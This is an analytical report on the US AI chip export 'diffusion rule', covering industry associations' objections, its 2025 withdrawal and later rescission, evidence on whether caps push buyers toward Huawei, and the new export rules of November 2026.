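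In their December letter, the associations objected that officials had labeled the rule "not economically significant", even though the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. The threshold concerned a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the value of an industry. But the associations were probably right about the label, because if an H100 costs $30,000, a rule that prevents the sale of 7,000 of them a year has an effect of $210 million.

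ITI made the most specific request. On January 7, 2025, its president, Jason Oxman, asked Commerce to issue a proposed rule instead of a final one, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*. A proposed rule would have given companies time to point out faults such as the treatment of failed chips. ITI must have known that, with 13 days left in President Biden's term, it would also have left the decision to his successor.

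On January 13, the day BIS released the rule, ITI and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) signed another letter with four business groups, including the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC). The letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), asked the president to stop issuing last-minute rules. It complained of regulations that demanded "immediate compliance", a poor description of the diffusion rule, which gave exporters 120 days to prepare. The SIA also said in its own *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that industry had had no "meaningful input".

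CCIA (2025) made the same complaint that day, though it did not sign the January letter. Its vice president for digital trade, Jonathan McHale, accepted that chip exports to adversaries raise legitimate security concerns. He asked the new administration to review the rule's content and how BIS had made it, without asking for repeal.

The complaint about consultation was largely justified. In the rule, BIS described a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies, but no comparable consultation with the companies that would have to comply. The law did not require BIS to take comments first. Still, a month of comments would have exposed problems like those with replacements and repairs, and BIS had allowed a month for its much narrower 2024 proposal.

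The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice did not sign either joint letter, and neither seems to have campaigned publicly against the rule. They may have lobbied in private or submitted some of the 67 comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received. NetChoice's silence is a little surprising because it had strongly attacked the 2023 order, which required only reports.

TechNet wanted to keep much of the rule. In a March letter to the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, it asked the government to keep the country-based approach, the exceptions for top-tier buyers and for manufacturing, and the flexibility on small purchases. It also wanted more computing power for countries that signed security agreements, and security standards in place of "arbitrary computing power thresholds". The SIA asked for a "significant rethink", but neither group wanted to end chip controls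 altogether.

### The withdrawal

Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that Commerce also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

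These reasons closely matched the associations' objections about complexity, competitiveness and offended allies. Commerce did not address their more detailed objections, such as those about counting wafers or the advantage for large cloud companies. It still aimed to keep chips from China, and on the same day it issued guidance calling for closer checks on buyers for hidden Chinese ownership.

Commerce's agreement with the associations is weak evidence that they were right. President Trump had already ordered a more permissive AI policy in January, and the SIA quoted his administration's words about "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on the first page of its April comments, so the associations were partly repeating the government's own views. Commerce also withdrew the rule before the caps had blocked any sales, so nobody can check the predicted losses against actual ones.

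The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026. In its agenda, BIS described the rule as rescinding parts of the diffusion rule. The office announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn the final rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, answered Senator Elizabeth Warren's question about the withdrawal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. It also found that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

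When BIS finally rescinded most of the diffusion rule in November 2026, it kept the manufacturing exception, which TechNet had asked it to preserve and the SIA had wanted to widen. It also kept the worldwide reach of the provision that extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

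## Do chip limits send buyers to Chinese suppliers? The evidence and the rules of 2026

Although nobody could test the market-loss argument directly once BIS had dropped the caps, it is a chain of claims, and there is some evidence about each of them:

1. Buyers who reach a limit still want more computing power.
2. A rival can supply it.
3. Buyers who switch to the rival do not come back.
4. US chip makers, having lost those sales, spend less on research.
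5. The US lead in AI shrinks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asserted most of this argument in its April 2025 comments. It predicted that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure products, "design out American technologies", and come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier. ITI's president had warned in January 2025 that the rule would cede the global market to competitors, and NetChoice had said something similar about cloud customers in 2024. The chip industry usually argues that lost sales are a public problem because they reduce funding for research. Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so foreign sales help pay for the next design.

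Some buyers would certainly have wanted more chips than the caps allowed. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and that could easily have used up 50,000 H100s. But the middle tier contained more than 100 countries, and most probably had no plans for anything so large. The argument therefore depends on what a fairly small group of buyers in places such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf states would have done.

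### The SIA's evidence

The SIA cited two newspaper reports as evidence that rivals were ready to take these customers. One was about Alibaba's cloud business offering more AI models and development tools overseas. The other was about Huawei's Arabic language model and its new data center in Egypt. The SIA gave no sales figures to support the claim.

The Huawei report appeared eight months before the diffusion rule and the Alibaba report six days after it, so neither can show what the caps would have done. Both also concern cloud services, and a customer who changes cloud provider does not necessarily change chip supplier. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could legally rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers until November 2026. A Malaysian bank that left Amazon for Alibaba might therefore still have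 been using American chips.

The SIA proposed a better test in the same comments, asking BIS to base controls on a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign products of comparable quality were available in sufficient quantities. The two sources it cited fall far short of such an assessment.

### What Huawei could supply

Huawei is the Chinese company best placed to replace Nvidia. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to buyers in China. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performed 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That allows a comparison with the country caps:

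780 × 16 = 12,480 TPP per chip, or about 79% of an H100.

200,000 chips × 12,480 = about 2.5 billion TPP, or 3.2 country caps.

Kessler had a reason to choose a low figure because he was defending his agency's controls. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, which would be 9.5 times the cap. At that output, Huawei could have met the excess demand of several countries, but only by exporting chips that Chinese companies also wanted.

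One attempted sale suggests how small the exports were. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, and her office retracted the remarks a day later. If these were 910Cs, they would have had the computing power of about 2,400 H100s, or 5% of Malaysia's cap. American pressure may also have discouraged buyers. A week before the announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, which makes switching to them less attractive whatever their quality.

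Huawei has improved since then. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had reportedly judged Chinese chips and software to be years away from a workable alternative. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. DeepSeek also released the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips, which should make it easier for other companies to switch. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but many foreign customers only want to run models.

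The main obstacle for Chinese suppliers is still the number of chips they can make. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. It found that China had plenty of energy but that Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia. As long as Huawei cannot fill its own country's data centers, it seems unlikely to take a large share of the market elsewhere. This could change within a few years, so the SIA's warning would be more plausible for a cap lasting until 2030 than for one ending in 2027.

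### Lost sales in China and elsewhere

US chip makers have lost a lot of business in China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. This loss is poor evidence against the diffusion rule, which left the limits on China as they were and added limits elsewhere.

The same problem affects the best-known academic study of the subject. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) compares American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover,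 and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost business by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries.

The study is good evidence that export controls cost American companies money. It does not measure the effect of BIS limits on sales to Poland or Malaysia, where a supplier can still sell up to the limit. A fall in a supplier's value also does not show that a Chinese rival took the sale.

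The best evidence on whether buyers return also comes from China. Chinese companies can buy Huawei's chips at home, and their government encourages them to. Yet according to press reports that Anthropic cited, they ordered $16 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Others obtained better chips illegally. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s, or 21 times the cap for one country.

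Buyers who had given up on American chips would not go to this trouble. The Chinese government could keep Nvidia out of China permanently. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips in 2025 because it wants to end the country's dependence on them. Few governments in the middle tier have a chip industry to protect, so their companies would be freer to return to American chips, although a company that had rewritten its software for Ascend chips would have to pay to rewrite it again.

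US policy toward China has moved from refusing chip sales to limiting them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, exporters can ship certain AI chips to China and Macau only if an independent laboratory in the United States tests the product and total shipments to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. China and Macau can therefore receive at most a third of the chips shipped to the three places. Because this limit rises with US sales, it avoids the SIA's complaint that fixed caps become outdated.

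### From lost sales to lost research

Nvidia's annual reports give little support to the claim that export controls have reduced research so far. BIS began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, near the end of the first year shown here:

| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue | Sales to China, including Hong Kong | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
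| To January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $12.9 billion |

Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled because it designed weaker chips that it could still sell there. Its research spending rose by 76%. These figures show that demand for AI influenced Nvidia's research budget far more than export controls did. They do not rule out harm from the controls, since Nvidia might have sold and spent even more without them, and smaller chip makers did not see the same growth.

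The caps could have reduced Nvidia's research spending by enough to matter if they had limited sales in many countries. Suppose buyers in a middle-tier country wanted 100,000 H100s over three years and the cap held them to 50,000. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion in sales, or $500 million a year. It spent about 10% of its revenue on research in the year to January 2025, so if it cut research in proportion, it would spend $50 million a year less, or 0.4% of its research budget. With 20 such countries, the cut would be about 8%.

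That calculation assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. American AI companies complained in 2025 that they could not get enough of them, so Nvidia could probably have sold most of the capped chips at home and lost little revenue. The caps would have cost US chip makers more if supply had caught up with demand. A shortage also weakens the case against the caps because, even without them, some foreign buyers would have turned to Huawei when Nvidia had nothing to sell them.

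### Anthropic's case for the caps

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued the opposite in its comment of April 29, 2025, urging Commerce to keep the diffusion rule and make parts of it stricter. It said power equipment and AI chips were too scarce for companies to build the necessary data centers both in the United States and abroad in the near term. Without caps, it argued, companies would build abroad because of cheap energy and subsidies, and within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centers for its own AI services.

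On this view, the lead that matters is in AI developers' computing power, whereas the SIA was mainly concerned with American chips' market share. A rule could strengthen one and weaken the other. For example, if a cap moves 50,000 chips from Malaysia to Texas, American developers gain computing power, but a Malaysian customer has a reason to buy from Huawei.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this outcome, just as the SIA's members had one in selling more chips. Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power, and it noted in the comment that American laboratories were short of it. Caps on foreign buyers would have left more for Anthropic, probably at a lower price.

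Some of its evidence is good. It calculated that the Ascend 910C performed 1.04 trillion operations per second for each watt, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. A data center using Huawei's chips would therefore need about twice the electricity for the same work. That matters in Singapore, where power is scarce, but less in a Gulf state with cheap energy.

Anthropic's evidence that earlier controls had slowed China is weaker. The company cited an Epoch AI analysis in which the computing power used to train leading American models grew fivefold each year from late 2021, while the Chinese figure grew threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power grows by a factor of 4.6 in three years. But the divergence began about a year before the controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have sustained it.

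Anthropic also warned that AI data centers could follow solar panels and batteries, industries that began in the United States and that Chinese companies now dominate. The comparison supports the SIA's argument at least as much as Anthropic's. Chinese solar and battery makers became dominant by producing at huge scale and selling worldwide, and the SIA feared that export limits would give Chinese chip makers the same opportunity.

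Anthropic wanted some details of the rule changed. Like several associations, it suggested letting middle-tier countries with strong security obtain more chips. But it also asked BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on small orders, which the SIA already considered too low. Anthropic worried that smugglers could place many orders just below the limit, and the later reports of chips reaching China suggest that it was right to worry about diversion through third countries.

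A more recent assessment partly supports both sides. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner recommended combining narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on Huawei, which is still far behind in production but has kept improving under the controls. The value of a control therefore depends on how the United States uses the time it gains, which neither the SIA's comments nor Anthropic's can settle.

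### The rules of 2026

The Trump administration has accepted part of the market-loss argument. In July 2025 the president ordered Commerce to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security again said that it wanted the world to adopt American technology when it announced the November 2026 rule. But the same administration has continued to write export controls, which raises the question of whether the associations object to such rules regardless of who issues them.

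In September 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS issued an interim final rule that extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed comments a month later, and its first recommendation was to avoid unilateral controls that put American industry at a disadvantage. It had made much the same argument against the Biden administration's rule, so its position seems to follow its members' interests rather than their party preferences.

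The rule that BIS drafted and withdrew in early 2026 can't provide such a test, because BIS never published a text for the associations to answer. The November 2026 rule is a much better test, and it is still open for formal comment.

That rule has two main parts. One concerns data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

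The threshold is so low that a customer with 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. BIS is therefore restricting much ordinary commercial computing as well as the training of the largest models, although it exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The other part requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It sets no country cap and exempts companies headquartered in the United States if exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Garekar expects this to create two tiers of operators in Singapore, with local companies needing licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

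This is close to the arrangement that the SIA called a "global oligopoly" in 2025. The exemption is broader than the old one in that large American cloud companies no longer have to meet the 7% limit for each country. If the SIA still believes chip makers need many customers, it has good reason to object again. CCIA has less reason to object because the exemption favors its cloud members. ITI has members on both sides and may find the provision awkward to discuss.

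The associations' complaint about process applies more strongly to this rule. The SIA was "deeply disappointed" when the Biden administration issued a rule with 120 days' notice, whereas this one took effect immediately. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce again skipped prior notice and comment. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. An association that protested in 2025 but accepted this procedure would be hard to take seriously on process.

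The market-loss argument applies differently to the two parts of the rule. Under one part, Chinese companies lose rented computing power, and they are the customers most likely to use Huawei's chips instead. BIS accepts losing their business because it wants to deny them American computing power. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race". In the five countries that now need licenses, BIS presumably wants legitimate customers to keep buying American chips, so any that switched would be a real loss.

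The first reactions in Malaysia and Singapore were not encouraging for Huawei. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply, AsiaOne reported. Singapore's government said it was looking for ways to give its companies "trusted access" to American technology, according to Garekar. These statements are only modest evidence of what companies there will do, because both governments have large investments to protect and officials were unlikely to announce a plan to buy from Huawei in the same week.

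SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure, which opponents of the rule will probably quote, combines several kinds of loss. BIS intended data centers to cancel contracts with Chinese tenants, for example, while a Singaporean company's order may only be waiting for a license. Supporting the market-loss argument requires a count of customers outside China who gave up on American chips and bought Chinese ones. The SIA's members are best placed to supply that count before the comment period closes, because they know which of their orders fell through and often why.
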